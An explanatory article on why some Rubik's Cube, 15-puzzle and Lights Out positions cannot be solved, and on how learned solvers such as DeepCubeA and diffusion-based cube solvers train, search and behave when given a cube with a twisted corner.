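# What learned puzzle solvers do when the puzzle cannot be solved

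## Why some puzzle positions cannot be solved, and how learned solvers work

The Rubik's Cube has 26 small pieces: eight corners with three colored stickers each, twelve edges with two, and six centers with one. Players scramble it by turning its faces and solve it by turning them again until each face shows a single color. On many cubes, a player can also break the rules, sometimes by accident, by forcing one corner piece a third of a turn around in its socket. Conrad, in *The 15-Puzzle (and Rubik's Cube)*, describes a three-color variant of the cube on which everything was in place except one corner, which had been twisted by accidental pressure. Conrad had to twist it back by hand, because no sequence of face turns rotates one corner and leaves the rest of the cube as it was.

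A learned solver combines a neural network, trained on a very large number of scrambled cubes, with a search procedure that uses the network's output to choose moves. It runs on a cube with a twisted corner just as it does on any other, because its input is only a list of which sticker sits where. In *Diffusion Models for Cayley Graphs*, Douglas and Fraser-Taliente (2025) asked whether the solver then finds a position near the goal and stops, and whether anything in the trained network shows that the goal is out of reach. To make sense of these questions, one first has to know why the goal is out of reach, which simple arithmetic explains.

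### The twelve orbits of the cube

The cube's state graph is a network with a dot for every arrangement of the cube and a link between two dots whenever one legal move turns one arrangement into the other. Solving a cube means finding a route through this graph from the scrambled arrangement to the solved one. For a cube scrambled by turning its faces, the shortest route is at most 26 quarter turns.

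Every turn can be undone, so moves between positions work in both directions. A position and all the positions reachable from it therefore form a set called an orbit. Legal moves connect any two positions in an orbit, and no legal move leads out of it. A position is unsolvable if it is in a different orbit from the goal. Writers on the cube also call such positions invalid.

If the cube is taken apart, its centers stay attached to the core. The eight corners can go back into their sockets in 8! ways, each in one of three orientations, and the twelve edges can go back into theirs in 12! ways, each in one of two. That makes 8! × 3^8 × 12! × 2^12 assemblies, or about 519 quintillion. Milewski and Frohardt state in *Seeing Algebraic Structure* that legal moves reach only a twelfth of them. The proof uses the cube's three invariants, which are quantities that no legal move changes. If two arrangements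 differ in an invariant, no sequence of legal moves connects them, and this can be known without searching the state graph.

The first is the total twist of the corners. Every corner piece has exactly one sticker that is white or yellow (the colors of the top and bottom faces). The corner's number is 0 if that sticker faces up or down, and otherwise the number of clockwise twists, 1 or 2, that would bring it there. Turning the top or bottom face changes none of these numbers. Turning the right face changes four of them, but as Milewski and Frohardt work out, two corners twist clockwise and two counterclockwise, so the twists cancel. The other side faces behave the same way. On a cube that started out solved, the eight numbers therefore always add up to a multiple of 3, which means the total twist is 0 modulo 3. Twisting one corner by hand changes the total to 1 or 2 modulo 3, and no later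 turn of a face can change it back.

A similar count applies to edges. Each edge piece is either in its default orientation or flipped. Under the convention in *Twenty-Five Moves Suffice for Rubik's Cube* (2008), only quarter turns of the front and back faces change edge orientation, and each such turn changes exactly four edges. The number of flipped edges therefore changes by 0, 2 or 4, so it stays even. A cube with one flipped edge and everything else in place cannot be solved, just like a cube with one twisted corner.

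The remaining invariant concerns the positions of the pieces. Any rearrangement can be made by a series of two-piece swaps. The number of swaps can vary, but for a given rearrangement it is either always even or always odd, and this is called the rearrangement's parity. A quarter turn moves four corners in a cycle, which is equivalent to three swaps, and does the same to four edges. Every quarter turn therefore changes both parities, so the parity of the corners always matches that of the edges. This means that turning faces can never swap two edges while leaving everything else in place.

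A cube can be solved if and only if it meets all three conditions. *The first law of cubology for the Rubik's Revenge* (Bonzio, Loi and Peruzzi, 2016) states this as a theorem and credits it to Bandelow, who named it the first law of cubology. Simon Fraser University's *The Fundamental Theorem of Cubology* outlines the harder half of the proof, that every cube meeting the conditions can be solved, by describing how to solve one. If the two parities are both odd, one quarter turn makes them even. An even rearrangement always breaks down into cycles of three pieces, and known move sequences cycle any three corners or any three edges, so a player can bring every piece home. Other known sequences fix the orientations by twisting two corners in opposite directions, or flipping two edges, without disturbing anything else. The number of flipped edges is even, so they can be fixed in pairs. Once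 the player has cancelled clockwise twists against counterclockwise ones, any twists that remain come in threes, and the same two-corner sequence clears those as well.

The corner twist can take three values, the edge flip can take two, and the parities either match or don't. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, each with 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 arrangements. A cube reassembled at random therefore has a one in twelve chance of being solvable.

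The twelve orbits have the same structure as well as the same size. Suppose we twist one particular corner piece in place in every arrangement in an orbit. Twisting that piece and then turning a face gives the same result as turning the face and then twisting the piece, so the twist maps the whole orbit onto another one and preserves every link between arrangements. Something similar works for edge flips and swaps, and Douglas and Fraser-Taliente describe all twelve orbits as copies of the same graph. A cube with a twisted corner is therefore in an orbit with as many arrangements as the solvable one, connected in the same way, but without the solved cube.

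Bonzio and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for the 4×4×4 cube, where the centers move and the edges come in pairs. The conditions on edges and parity differ, but the corner condition is the same, so a single twisted corner also makes a 4×4×4 cube unsolvable.

### The 15-puzzle and Lights Out

The 15-puzzle is a four-by-four tray with fifteen numbered sliding tiles and one gap. It has a single invariant, which makes some positions unsolvable. In the most famous one, the tiles are in order except that 14 and 15 are swapped, and the player has to put them right. Each slide swaps the gap with a neighboring tile. If the tray is colored like a chessboard, the gap changes color with every slide, so it can only return to its own corner after an even number of slides. Exchanging only 14 and 15 takes an odd number of swaps, so the player can't do it.

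W. W. Johnson published this argument in 1879, and W. E. Story showed in the second part of the same paper that every even rearrangement of the tiles can be reached. *Parity Property of Hexagonal Sliding Puzzles* (Karpman and Roldán, 2022) explains that the two results together split the arrangements into two large sets by parity. With the gap in its corner, each set contains 15!/2 = 653,837,184,000 arrangements. Conrad recounts that many people still announced solutions, but either could not repeat them before witnesses or had misunderstood the challenge, and that from the 1890s Sam Loyd could safely offer $1,000 for a solution.

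Lights Out is a grid of lights, five by five in the original 1995 game. Pressing a light switches it and its direct neighbors, and the aim is to turn everything off. The order of the presses makes no difference and pressing the same light twice does nothing, so a solution is just a set of buttons. *Lights Out on graphs* (2019) puts the condition for solvability into one equation. Write patterns of lights and choices of buttons as strings of 0s and 1s, with 1 + 1 = 0. A player can get from pattern i to pattern f exactly when some choice of buttons a satisfies

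f = i + Na,

where the matrix N records which lights each button switches.

On some Lights Out boards, pressing certain sets of buttons leaves every light unchanged. *Lights Out! A game of combinatorics and linear algebra* (Marcarini and Morais, 2026), which studies a triangular version of the game, calls these sets quiet patterns and shows that they determine which starting positions can be solved. On the five-by-five board, one quiet pattern consists of the first, third and fifth buttons of every row except the middle row. Every button on the board switches an even number of the lights at these twelve positions. This is equivalent to the pattern being quiet, because button A switches light B exactly when button B switches light A. So if an odd number of the twelve lights is on at the start, an odd number will always be on, and the puzzle cannot be solved. This is the case when only one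 corner light is on.

For all three puzzles, a short program can determine whether a position is solvable. On the cube, it adds eight numbers, adds twelve more, and compares the parity of two short lists. It needs no search or training, and its answer comes with a certificate, meaning evidence that anyone can check independently. The certificate is the invariant that fails to match if the cube is unsolvable, or a list of moves if it is solvable. However, somebody has to know the rule, and the builders of learned solvers set out to do without such knowledge.

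### How the solvers learn

The strongest program that Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019) used for comparison always finds a shortest solution to the Rubik's cube, using group theory and 182 gigabytes of stored tables. Their own program, DeepCubeA, was meant to do the same given only the moves and a description of the solved state. It trains on cubes scrambled from the solved state by k random moves, where k is equally likely to be any number from 1 to a fixed maximum. It would not learn by turning faces at random and being rewarded for solving the cube, because random turns almost never reach the one solved arrangement among 43 quintillion.

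What its network learns is the cost-to-go, the number of moves still needed to reach the goal. For each training cube s the program looks at the twelve cubes one quarter turn away, takes the smallest of the network's current estimates for them, adds one for the move itself, and adjusts the network toward that figure:

J′(s) = min over moves a of [ 1 + J(A(s, a)) ].

Here J is the network's estimate and A(s, a) is the cube that results from making move a on s. Only the solved cube has a fixed value, a cost of zero, and correct values spread outward from there. Agostinelli and colleagues saw this in training, when the network became good at cubes a few moves from the goal before it became good at distant ones. Its estimates for distant cubes stayed less accurate but still ranked cubes correctly by difficulty.

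The network alone does not solve cubes reliably, so DeepCubeA uses its estimates in a search called weighted A*. The search keeps a collection of cubes it has reached and repeatedly extends the ones with the lowest value of λg + h, where g is the number of moves made so far, h is the network's cost-to-go estimate, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 test cubes and found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them. The other solutions were two or four moves longer. A* is guaranteed to find shortest solutions only if h never overestimates, and DeepCubeA's network may overestimate. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) is part of a line of research that aims to train networks not to overestimate.

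Later solvers kept DeepCubeA's central trick and simplified the rest. EfficientCube, introduced by Takano (2021) in *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube*, does not estimate distances to the goal. It scrambles a solved cube with 26 random moves and trains a network to predict the last move from the resulting state. To solve a cube, it predicts the last move, undoes it, and repeats until it reaches the goal. This favors short solutions because a particular scramble of N moves, drawn from 12 possible moves, occurs with probability 1/12^N, so a short route to any given cube appears far more often in the training data than any single long one. With a fifth of DeepCubeA's training examples, EfficientCube solved the same 1,000 test cubes and found shortest solutions for 69.6% of them.

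*A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* (Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues, 2025) simplifies in another way, by training a network to predict how many random moves produced a scrambled cube. The same cube can arise from scrambles of different lengths, so the network approximates the average length of a random walk from the solved cube to this one. This average is not the cost-to-go, but Douglas and Fraser-Taliente point out that it works just as well for choosing moves as long as it rises whenever the true distance rises, which they consider plausible. Training is faster because it doesn't require computing estimates for neighboring cubes. On identical hardware it took 4 hours 40 minutes, against more than 86 hours for EfficientCube.

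The results are also much better. One trained network with a very wide search found shortest solutions for 97.3% of the DeepCubeA test cubes, and taking the best answer from 26 separately trained networks raised that above 98%. The conference version, *A machine learning approach that beats Rubik's cubes* (Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), also covers the 4×4×4 and 5×5×5 cubes, with shorter solutions than any available solver had produced.

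### Greedy play and beam search

A policy is a rule that picks the next move from the current arrangement. The simplest policy to build from any of these networks is greedy play, in which the program rates each cube one move away, makes the move that leads to the best-rated one, and repeats. It keeps no record of alternatives. If the network rates an unsolved cube as closer to the goal than all its neighbors, greedy play that reaches this cube has to move off it and will very likely move back.

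Beam search guards against this by advancing many candidates at once. The program generates all the neighbors of the starting cube, removes duplicates, has the network rate the rest, and keeps the best W, where W is a fixed number called the beam width. It then does the same with the neighbors of the cubes it kept, going one move deeper each round, until the solved cube appears among the candidates. With a width of 1, beam search is greedy play. Chervov and colleagues rank each cube by the network's estimate for it, whereas Takano ranks whole paths by multiplying the probabilities of all their moves.

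The method is not guaranteed to find a solution. If the right path looks bad for a few moves, the search drops it from the beam and does not return to it. A wider beam makes this less likely but takes more computation. At W = 2^18 (262,144 positions), each round on the 3×3×3 cube involves about three million neighbors. Litvak (2026), in *One Global Beam Across Many GPUs*, ran a single beam of 2.9 billion positions on the 4×4×4 cube, spread over eight graphics processors. One round, with nearly 70 billion candidate moves, took about fifteen minutes. The run went eight moves deep and did not solve a cube.

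A beam search also needs a rule for when to stop. The solver of Chervov and colleagues records a cube as unsolved after 200 rounds without success, and it also stops if the beam contains only positions it has already visited. Neither rule distinguishes a hard cube from an impossible one, and the program cannot report that a cube has no solution.

In March 2026, Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues showed how much these solvers depend on the search. Their paper, *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks*, compares the Chervov solver, which they call the state of the art, with their own, which learns move probabilities under a training objective that penalizes long routes. The table gives the share of solvable 3×3×3 test cubes that each solver solved within 100 steps.

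| Beam width | Random-walk network (Chervov) | Flow network (Morozov) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy play) | 0% | 47.1% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 98.4% |
| 64 | 68.7% | 100% |
| 512 | 100% | 100% |

At large widths the difference vanishes, and at 2^18 the Chervov solver's solutions are slightly shorter on average (21.15 moves against 21.20). So the best learned solvers perform about equally on the 3×3×3 cube when they search widely, but still differ when they play greedily. The top row also matters for unsolvable cubes, because if a solver fails greedily on every *solvable* cube in the test, its greedy failure on a cube with a twisted corner is not evidence that the cube is unsolvable. Failure begins to count as evidence only at widths where the solver reliably solves solvable cubes.

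### Where the training positions come from

DeepCubeA, EfficientCube and the Chervov solver all get their training cubes by scrambling a solved one, and the training paths of Morozov and colleagues also start at the goal. Face turns never take a cube out of its orbit, so a scramble of 26 moves or 10,000 ends in the solved cube's orbit, with a total corner twist of 0 modulo 3, an even number of flipped edges, and matching corner and edge permutation parities.

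The cube and 15-puzzle tests also come from scrambling solved puzzles. Agostinelli and colleagues made their 1,000 test cubes with between 1,000 and 10,000 random turns each, and Takano reported percentages on the same set, as did Chervov and colleagues. For Lights Out, the builders happened to choose a seven-by-seven board, on which every position can be cleared. Agostinelli and colleagues cite a theorem that any solution on this board without repeated presses is a shortest one. This rules out quiet patterns, and therefore unsolvable positions, because a quiet pattern would be a way to "solve" a dark board that takes longer than doing nothing. Morozov and colleagues explicitly assume in their mathematics that every position has a path to the goal.

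Some of these networks trained on billions of cubes, all of them solvable. None of the cubes had just one twisted corner or came from any of the eleven orbits that do not contain the goal, which together hold 476 quintillion arrangements.

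## What mathematics predicts before any experiment

No solver described so far was trained on unsolvable positions, so only an experiment can show exactly what one does with a twisted cube. Three results can still be proved in advance. The training loss does not constrain the network's output for unsolvable positions. The cost-to-go update would never settle if such positions were added to the training set. Greedy play that cannot reach the goal must end in a loop. A fourth prediction, that a network will treat a twisted cube much like a valid one, is unproven, and there is also reason to expect the opposite.

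### The loss leaves unsolvable positions out

DeepXube is a software package that applies DeepCubeA's training method, and several newer ones, to any puzzle a user can program. Agostinelli (2026), in *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions*, gives the quantity that training minimizes. For a puzzle with one fixed goal it is

L(θ) = (1/N) × the sum over i of [ h′(s_i) − h_θ(s_i) ]²,

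where s_1 to s_N are the training positions, h_θ is the network's estimate of the cost-to-go, and h′ is the target, computed from the estimates for neighboring positions. Scrambling from the goal yields only solvable positions, and their neighbors are solvable too. Now imagine two networks that agree on every solvable cube, while one outputs 5 for every cube with a single twisted corner and the other outputs 5,000. Every term in the sum is the same for both, so their losses are equal, and nothing in training favors either.

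This proof does not mean that the output for a twisted cube will be random, because the same weights produce the outputs for solvable and unsolvable cubes, and every adjustment for solvable cubes also shifts the outputs for unsolvable ones. DeepCubeA trained on 10 billion scrambled cubes, by Douglas and Fraser-Taliente's count, which is about one in four billion of the solvable positions, so nearly every solvable cube it is given will also be new. But only its estimates for solvable cubes have to fit a chain of neighbors that ends at the goal.

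DeepXube lets users generate training problems however they like, so a user could include twisted cubes. But if the user turns on hindsight experience replay, then whenever a search fails to reach the goal within its allotted iterations, the program picks one of the deepest positions the search reached and makes a new goal from it. Every search then provides an example of a goal being reached, so a twisted cube would enter the training set as a solvable puzzle with a different goal.

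### What the update does with no goal to anchor it

Suppose the twisted cubes are kept and the solved cube is still the goal. Start with an estimate of zero everywhere, as DeepXube does, and repeatedly apply DeepCubeA's update (one plus the lowest estimate among the neighbors) to every unsolved position at once. After n rounds, the estimate for a solvable cube d moves from the goal is the smaller of n and d, so every solvable cube has its correct value from round 26 on. Every position in the twisted cube's orbit has an estimate of n after n rounds, and these estimates keep rising for as long as the updates continue.

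Other starting values don't help, because no set of finite estimates can satisfy

J(s) = 1 + min over moves a of J(A(s, a))

throughout an orbit that lacks the goal. An orbit has finitely many positions, so one of them has the lowest estimate. Its neighbors' estimates are at least as high, which makes the right-hand side at least one greater than the left. The only consistent answer is infinity, which is also the true cost of solving an unsolvable cube.

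Planning researchers met the same difficulty in problems where actions have uncertain outcomes. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a dead end as any state from which the probability of reaching the goal is zero, which would include an unsolvable cube. Updating every state in this way, called value iteration, does not converge when dead ends exist. One would have to detect that some costs are diverging, and in 2012 they knew of no general way to do it. This can be done on the cube, because after enough exact updates any estimate above 26 belongs to an unsolvable position. But that test relies on knowing that every solvable position can be solved in at most 26 quarter turns, and the solvers are supposed to work without being told such facts.

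Kolobov and colleagues propose a finite penalty for failure. In their example, someone with a ticket for a concert in another city that same day must choose between an expensive private jet and a cheap flight with a risky connection. Missing the concert costs no more than the ticket. In their model, an agent gives up and takes a penalty D if it expects reaching the goal to be at least as bad. With D = 27 on the cube, the update would leave the estimate correct for every solvable position and settle at 27 for every unsolvable one.

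They also consider dropping costs and maximizing the probability of reaching the goal. On a puzzle without chance, that probability is 1 for a solvable position and 0 for an unsolvable one, which seems to be the output one would want from a network. The corresponding update sets P(s) to the highest P among the neighbors, and it also has an anchoring problem. In an orbit without the goal, setting P to 0 everywhere satisfies the update, but so does setting it to 0.5 or 1 everywhere. Kolobov and colleagues therefore add a separate step that builds the graph of transitions under the currently best actions to find and eliminate such traps.

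Many learning systems avoid infinite values by discounting, which means multiplying future costs by a factor γ slightly below 1. The update becomes J(s) = 1 + γ × min J(next), and in an orbit without the goal the estimates now settle at 1/(1 − γ), the solution of c = 1 + γc. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) describes how a discounted problem is equivalent to an undiscounted one in which every policy eventually stops, which explains why the limit is finite. In the undiscounted version, the game ends with probability 1 − γ after each move, so it lasts 1/(1 − γ) moves on average. A solvable cube at distance d gets the value (1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, unsolvable cubes settle at 100 and the hardest solvable ones at about 23, so the two are easy to tell apart. With γ = 0.9, the values are 10 and 9.35, and a network's ordinary errors could easily exceed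 that gap.

All of this holds exactly for a table with one entry per position. A neural network would follow it only approximately, and because it uses the same weights for every position, rising estimates for twisted cubes might also raise the estimates for solvable ones.

Adding unsolvable positions to the training data fails sooner for solvers that don't use this update, because those positions have no correct answer to train on. No scramble turns the solved cube into a twisted one, so the Chervov network has no number of moves to learn and EfficientCube has no last move to predict. Douglas and Fraser-Taliente train their network on the ratio p_{t−1}(y)/p_t(x), where p_t(x) is the probability that a random walk from the goal is at x after t moves and y is a neighbor of x. In an unsolvable orbit, both probabilities are zero at every t, so the target is 0/0, which is undefined.

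### Why a twisted cube should look ordinary

The network's output for a twisted cube therefore depends on how the network generalizes, so what follows is an argument rather than a proof. The twelve orbits are copies of the same graph. If a network ignored the twist of one particular corner piece, it would choose the same moves for a valid cube and its twisted copy, and a sequence that solved the valid cube would leave the twisted one solved except for that corner.

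One reason to expect something like this is that twisting a corner barely changes the input. In the usual encoding, as Douglas and Fraser-Taliente describe it, each input is 1 if a given sticker is in a given place and 0 otherwise. The twist moves three of the 48 movable stickers, so six of the 48 × 48 = 2,304 inputs change.

The other reason is that a twist can't be detected from only part of the cube. Any seven corners of a twisted cube, together with all twelve edges, also appear in some valid cube, because the eighth corner can always be turned so that the corner twists sum to 0 modulo 3. A feature that reads only some of the corners therefore cannot separate valid cubes from twisted ones. The network would have to combine all eight, and training gives it no reason to, since the sum was 0 modulo 3 on every cube it saw and a constant doesn't help predict distance. Networks can learn sums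 of this kind when the task depends on them, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, with networks trained on every pair of inputs.

The argument has a weak point because a twisted cube can be made valid by turning any one of its eight corners the right way. The eight resulting cubes are equally similar to it in stickers, but they need not be equally far from solved. If a cube's only fault is one twisted corner, turning that corner back solves it, while turning another leaves two corners twisted and many moves still to make. The network cannot treat the twisted cube like all eight at once, and mathematics does not determine which one its output will resemble most, or whether the output will be some sort of average.

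*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) supports a rival expectation. It reports that as inputs get further from the training data, a network's predictions often drift toward a constant, close to the best prediction that ignores the input. For a network trained on squared error, that best prediction is the average of its training targets. If this happened on a twisted cube, all twelve moves would get about the same estimate, and the search would have almost no guidance. A twisted cube changes only six inputs, which doesn't seem far enough from the training data for a strong drift, but distance inside the network may not match the number of changed stickers.

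### Why greedy play must loop

We can predict greedy play with more certainty, whatever the network has learned. A solver that follows a fixed rule and keeps no memory always makes the same move from the same position. An orbit has finitely many positions, so a run that never reaches the goal must eventually revisit one, and from then on it repeats the same loop. No move means "stop", so the loop continues until something outside the rule ends it, usually a limit on the number of moves.

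For greedy play guided by cost-to-go estimates one can say more. Call the position after t moves s_t. One of the moves available at s_{t+1} leads straight back to s_t, and greedy play takes the neighbor with the lowest estimate, so

J(s_{t+2}) ≤ J(s_t).

The estimate at step t+2 is therefore never higher than at step t. Once the run is in its loop, the estimate can't fall either, since the run has to return to where it was. If no two positions have the same estimate, then s_{t+2} and s_t must be the same position. So the solver repeatedly turns one face a quarter turn and back. Longer loops require tied estimates, or a solver such as EfficientCube that chooses moves directly, without rating the positions they lead to.

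The loop also shows that some of the estimates are wrong. Correct estimates would fall by one with each move along the route, which is impossible all the way around a loop. If we add up the errors, 1 + J(s_{t+1}) − J(s_t), the estimates cancel and leave an average error of exactly one move per step. This is true of every greedy loop in every network, including loops on solvable cubes, so we can't determine from a loop alone whether a cube is solvable. *Beyond Single-Step Updates* (2025) studies "depression regions", areas where a learned heuristic is too low and a search lingers, and the Chervov network in the last section solved none of the solvable test cubes by greedy play.

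The proof doesn't apply to solvers that don't follow a fixed rule. One that picks moves at random will wander instead, and one that keeps a record of the positions it has visited can avoid returning to them. The network of Douglas and Fraser-Taliente takes the time as an extra input, which starts at 30 in their cube experiments and counts down. Their basic backward walk ends when it reaches the goal or the time reaches zero, so on an unsolvable cube it stops after 30 moves, wherever it is.

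### A puzzle small enough to check by hand

The smallest sliding puzzle has three tiles and a gap on a two-by-two tray. Its goal, written row by row, is `1 2 / 3 _`. There are 4! = 24 arrangements. The four squares form a ring, and a move slides a tile along the ring into the gap, so the tiles can never pass each other. Read clockwise from tile 1, their order is either 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3, 2. This cyclic order is the puzzle's invariant. Every position allows exactly two moves, and each of the two orbits is a cycle of twelve positions.

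We can use the Manhattan distance in place of a network. This classic estimate adds up how many squares each tile is from its home. The table follows both rings as the gap moves counterclockwise, one starting from the goal and the other from the goal with tiles 1 and 2 swapped. After step 11, each ring returns to its start.

| Step | Solvable ring | Distance | Unsolvable ring | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
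| 0 | `1 2 / 3 _` | 0 | `2 1 / 3 _` | 2 |
| 1 | `1 _ / 3 2` | 1 | `2 _ / 3 1` | 3 |
| 2 | `_ 1 / 3 2` | 2 | `_ 2 / 3 1` | 2 |
| 3 | `3 1 / _ 2` | 3 | `3 2 / _ 1` | 3 |
| 4 | `3 1 / 2 _` | 4 | `3 2 / 1 _` | 2 |
| 5 | `3 _ / 2 1` | 5 | `3 _ / 1 2` | 3 |
| 6 | `_ 3 / 2 1` | 6 | `_ 3 / 1 2` | 4 |
| 7 | `2 3 / _ 1` | 5 | `1 3 / _ 2` | 3 |
| 8 | `2 3 / 1 _` | 4 | `1 3 / 2 _` | 4 |
| 9 | `2 _ / 1 3` | 3 | `1 _ / 2 3` | 3 |
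| 10 | `_ 2 / 1 3` | 2 | `_ 1 / 2 3` | 4 |
| 11 | `1 2 / _ 3` | 1 | `2 1 / _ 3` | 3 |

On the solvable ring, the Manhattan distance is exactly the number of moves needed to solve the puzzle. It rises from 0 to 6 and back down around the ring, and greedy play solves every position by a shortest route. On the unsolvable ring, the same formula gives values of 2, 3 or 4. These values also occur on the solvable ring, so a solver that used only the distance would estimate that `2 1 / 3 _` is two moves from solved.

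Greedy play from that position must move to one of two neighbors, both at distance 3. If it slides tile 3 to the right, it reaches `2 1 / _ 3`, whose neighbors are at 2 and 4, so it goes straight back. If it slides tile 1 down, it reaches `2 _ / 3 1`, where there is a tie because the position it came from and `_ 2 / 3 1` are both at 2. What happens next depends on how the program breaks ties. If it prefers vertical slides, it goes back and alternates between those two positions. If it moves the gap counterclockwise, it passes through `_ 2 / 3 1` to a third low point, `3 2 / 1 _`, continues to `3 _ / 1 2`, and then alternates between the last two. If it chooses at random, it moves forever among the seven positions at steps 11 and 0 to 5, because at each end of that stretch the neighbor inside it has the lower distance.

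The two rings differ in a way that can be detected without knowing the tiles' order. Every unsolved position on the solvable ring has a neighbor with a lower distance, as it must when the estimates are exact, but five positions on the unsolvable ring (steps 0, 2, 4, 7 and 9) do not. On this puzzle, one such position is enough to show that the goal can't be reached. On the cube, a trained network's estimates are never exact, so solvable positions can also lack a neighbor with a lower estimate.

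### Proof by exhaustion, and what it costs

A search that records the positions it has reached can prove a puzzle unsolvable, which greedy play cannot do. A* search, as Agostinelli describes it, keeps a "closed dictionary" of these positions and adds a position to its queue only if the position is new or the route to it is shorter than before. In a finite orbit the queue eventually runs empty, and by then the search has seen every reachable position. If the goal was not among them, the puzzle is unsolvable. On the small ring, the proof requires visiting twelve positions.

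A better learned heuristic doesn't reduce the work this proof takes. Heuristics save work by letting the search skip unpromising positions, but this proof requires exploring every position. The networks in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* reduced the work of A* on solvable 2×2×2 cubes by up to 83%. On a 2×2×2 cube with a twisted corner they would save nothing, because A* would have to explore all 3.7 million positions in the orbit. The largest search limit used with the 2×2×2 cube was 10,000 positions, so the search would have stopped after exploring less than 0.3% of them.

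Beam search cannot prove even a much smaller puzzle unsolvable unless the beam is wide enough to keep every position, because the goal may lie beyond a position it discarded. DeepXube's version also keeps no closed dictionary, so it could go around the ring of twelve indefinitely.

Checking every position is easy for the 8-puzzle, which has eight tiles on a three-by-three tray and 9!/2 = 181,440 positions in each orbit. For the 15-puzzle the number is 16!/2, or about 10.5 trillion, counting every position of the gap. Korf and Schultze (2005), in *Large-Scale Parallel Breadth-First Search*, searched outward from the solved position one move at a time, which took 28 days and 8 hours and up to 1.4 terabytes of disk space. They found exactly 16!/2 positions, the farthest of them 80 moves away. The search does not independently prove that tiles 14 and 15 cannot be swapped, because it relied on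 the parity rule that Johnson had proved in 1879. To save memory, Korf and Schultze stored the positions of only some of the tiles and used that rule to work out the last two.

The cube's orbit is about four million times larger than the 15-puzzle's. Going through it at the speed of the 15-puzzle run would take some 320,000 years. In *God's Number is 20*, Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues (2010) covered all 43 quintillion solvable positions to prove that 20 moves are always enough, counting a half turn as one move. They used the cube's group structure to split the problem into 2.2 billion parts of 19.5 billion positions each, and solved each part as a whole. The same knowledge of the cube's structure also makes it possible to check a position's corners without a search, by adding up their eight twists.

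Knowing how far a solvable cube can be from the goal would shorten the search enormously. If the distance is never more than 26 quarter turns, some position on a shortest solution lies within 13 turns of both ends. One could list every position within 13 turns of the twisted cube and every position within 13 turns of the solved one, and if the lists have no position in common, there is no solution. Excluding move sequences that immediately undo a turn, there are at most 41 trillion to consider from each end, only about four times the number of positions in the 15-puzzle's orbit. Douglas and Fraser-Taliente's solver searches from both ends, but it lists at most the positions within seven turns of the goal, and from the other end it runs a beam search that discards most of what it finds.

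Learned solvers examine only a tiny fraction of the orbit. With a beam of 2^18 positions and a limit of 200 rounds, the Chervov solver examines at most about 630 million neighbors, or one for every 69 billion positions in the orbit. In practice, a search on a twisted cube always runs until it reaches its limit.

Programs that prove planning problems unsolvable also use either exhaustive search or invariants. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) compares several of them on scheduling problems with durations and overlapping actions. Most have to cover every possible discrete state, and the number of these states becomes very large when many actions can overlap. nuXmv instead looks for an invariant strong enough to rule out the goal, which is why it does particularly well on two groups of problems. OPTIC identified 101 unsolvable problems before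 it started searching, because it detected that no robot had enough battery charge to move.

Some puzzles have no invariant that a short program can check. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, by Demaine and Hearn, surveys how hard it is to decide whether puzzles have solutions. For one-player puzzles with no fixed limit on the number of moves, the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour, played on boards of any size, is one example. Unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false, no fast method, including a trained network, can tell the solvable positions of such a puzzle from the unsolvable ones in every case.

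## The direct test: a cube solver given cubes with a twisted corner

Only one published experiment seems to have tested a learned solver on Rubik's cubes that face turns cannot solve. It takes up about a page of the paper on diffusion models that Douglas and Fraser-Taliente posted on 7 March 2025, and no replication or follow-up seems to have appeared. The paper is mainly about training better solvers, but Douglas and Fraser-Taliente also ask whether a solver given an impossible cube finds a nearby position and stops, and whether the trained model gives any clue that the state graph is disconnected. They ask because several open problems in mathematics come down to whether a graph of this kind is connected.

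Their experiment partly answers the first question but barely addresses the second. The reasons depend on how the solver picks its moves and what makes it stop.

### Running a scramble backwards

A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, learns to reverse a process that gradually destroys structure. For images, the process adds random noise to a picture until only noise is left. For the cube, Douglas and Fraser-Taliente use a random walk that starts at the solved state and makes T face turns. If T is large enough, the walk can end in almost any state that face turns can reach from the solved cube, and its end point gives almost no information about where it began.

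Now suppose such a walk is at cube x after t moves, and we want to know where it was one move earlier. If every move was a random choice among the twelve quarter turns, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it was at a particular neighbor y:

P(y at time t−1, given x at time t) = (1/12) × p_{t−1}(y) / p_t(x).

The factor 1/12 is the chance that a walk at y makes the move to x. The ratio p_{t−1}(y)/p_t(x) is the probability that a walk is at y after t−1 moves, divided by the probability that it is at x after t moves. Douglas and Fraser-Taliente call this ratio the score, and it is all the network has to learn.

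For example, suppose a cube is scrambled by turning the right face and then the left face. Turning the left face first produces the same cube, so two of the 144 equally likely two-move walks end here, and p_2(x) = 2/144. The cube with only the right face turned has p_1 = 1/12, which makes the ratio 6 and the probability 6/12, or one half. The cube with only the left face turned has the same probability. The other ten neighbors cannot be reached in one move from the solved cube, so their ratio is zero. The backward walk therefore always undoes one of the two turns, which brings the cube one move closer to solved.

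With exact scores, a backward walk from any cube within reach would arrive at the solved cube exactly when the time runs out. Because the network's scores are approximate, the program runs a beam search over backward walks. At each step, it samples several next moves for each walk, computes the probability of every extended walk, and keeps the most probable ones.

The exact backward process makes all routes of length T equally likely, and far more of them are winding than direct. A search that starts with the clock set to 30 moves therefore favors paths that use all 30, which matters for the twisted cubes. Douglas and Fraser-Taliente can counter this by rerunning the search with the clock set to the length of the solution they just found.

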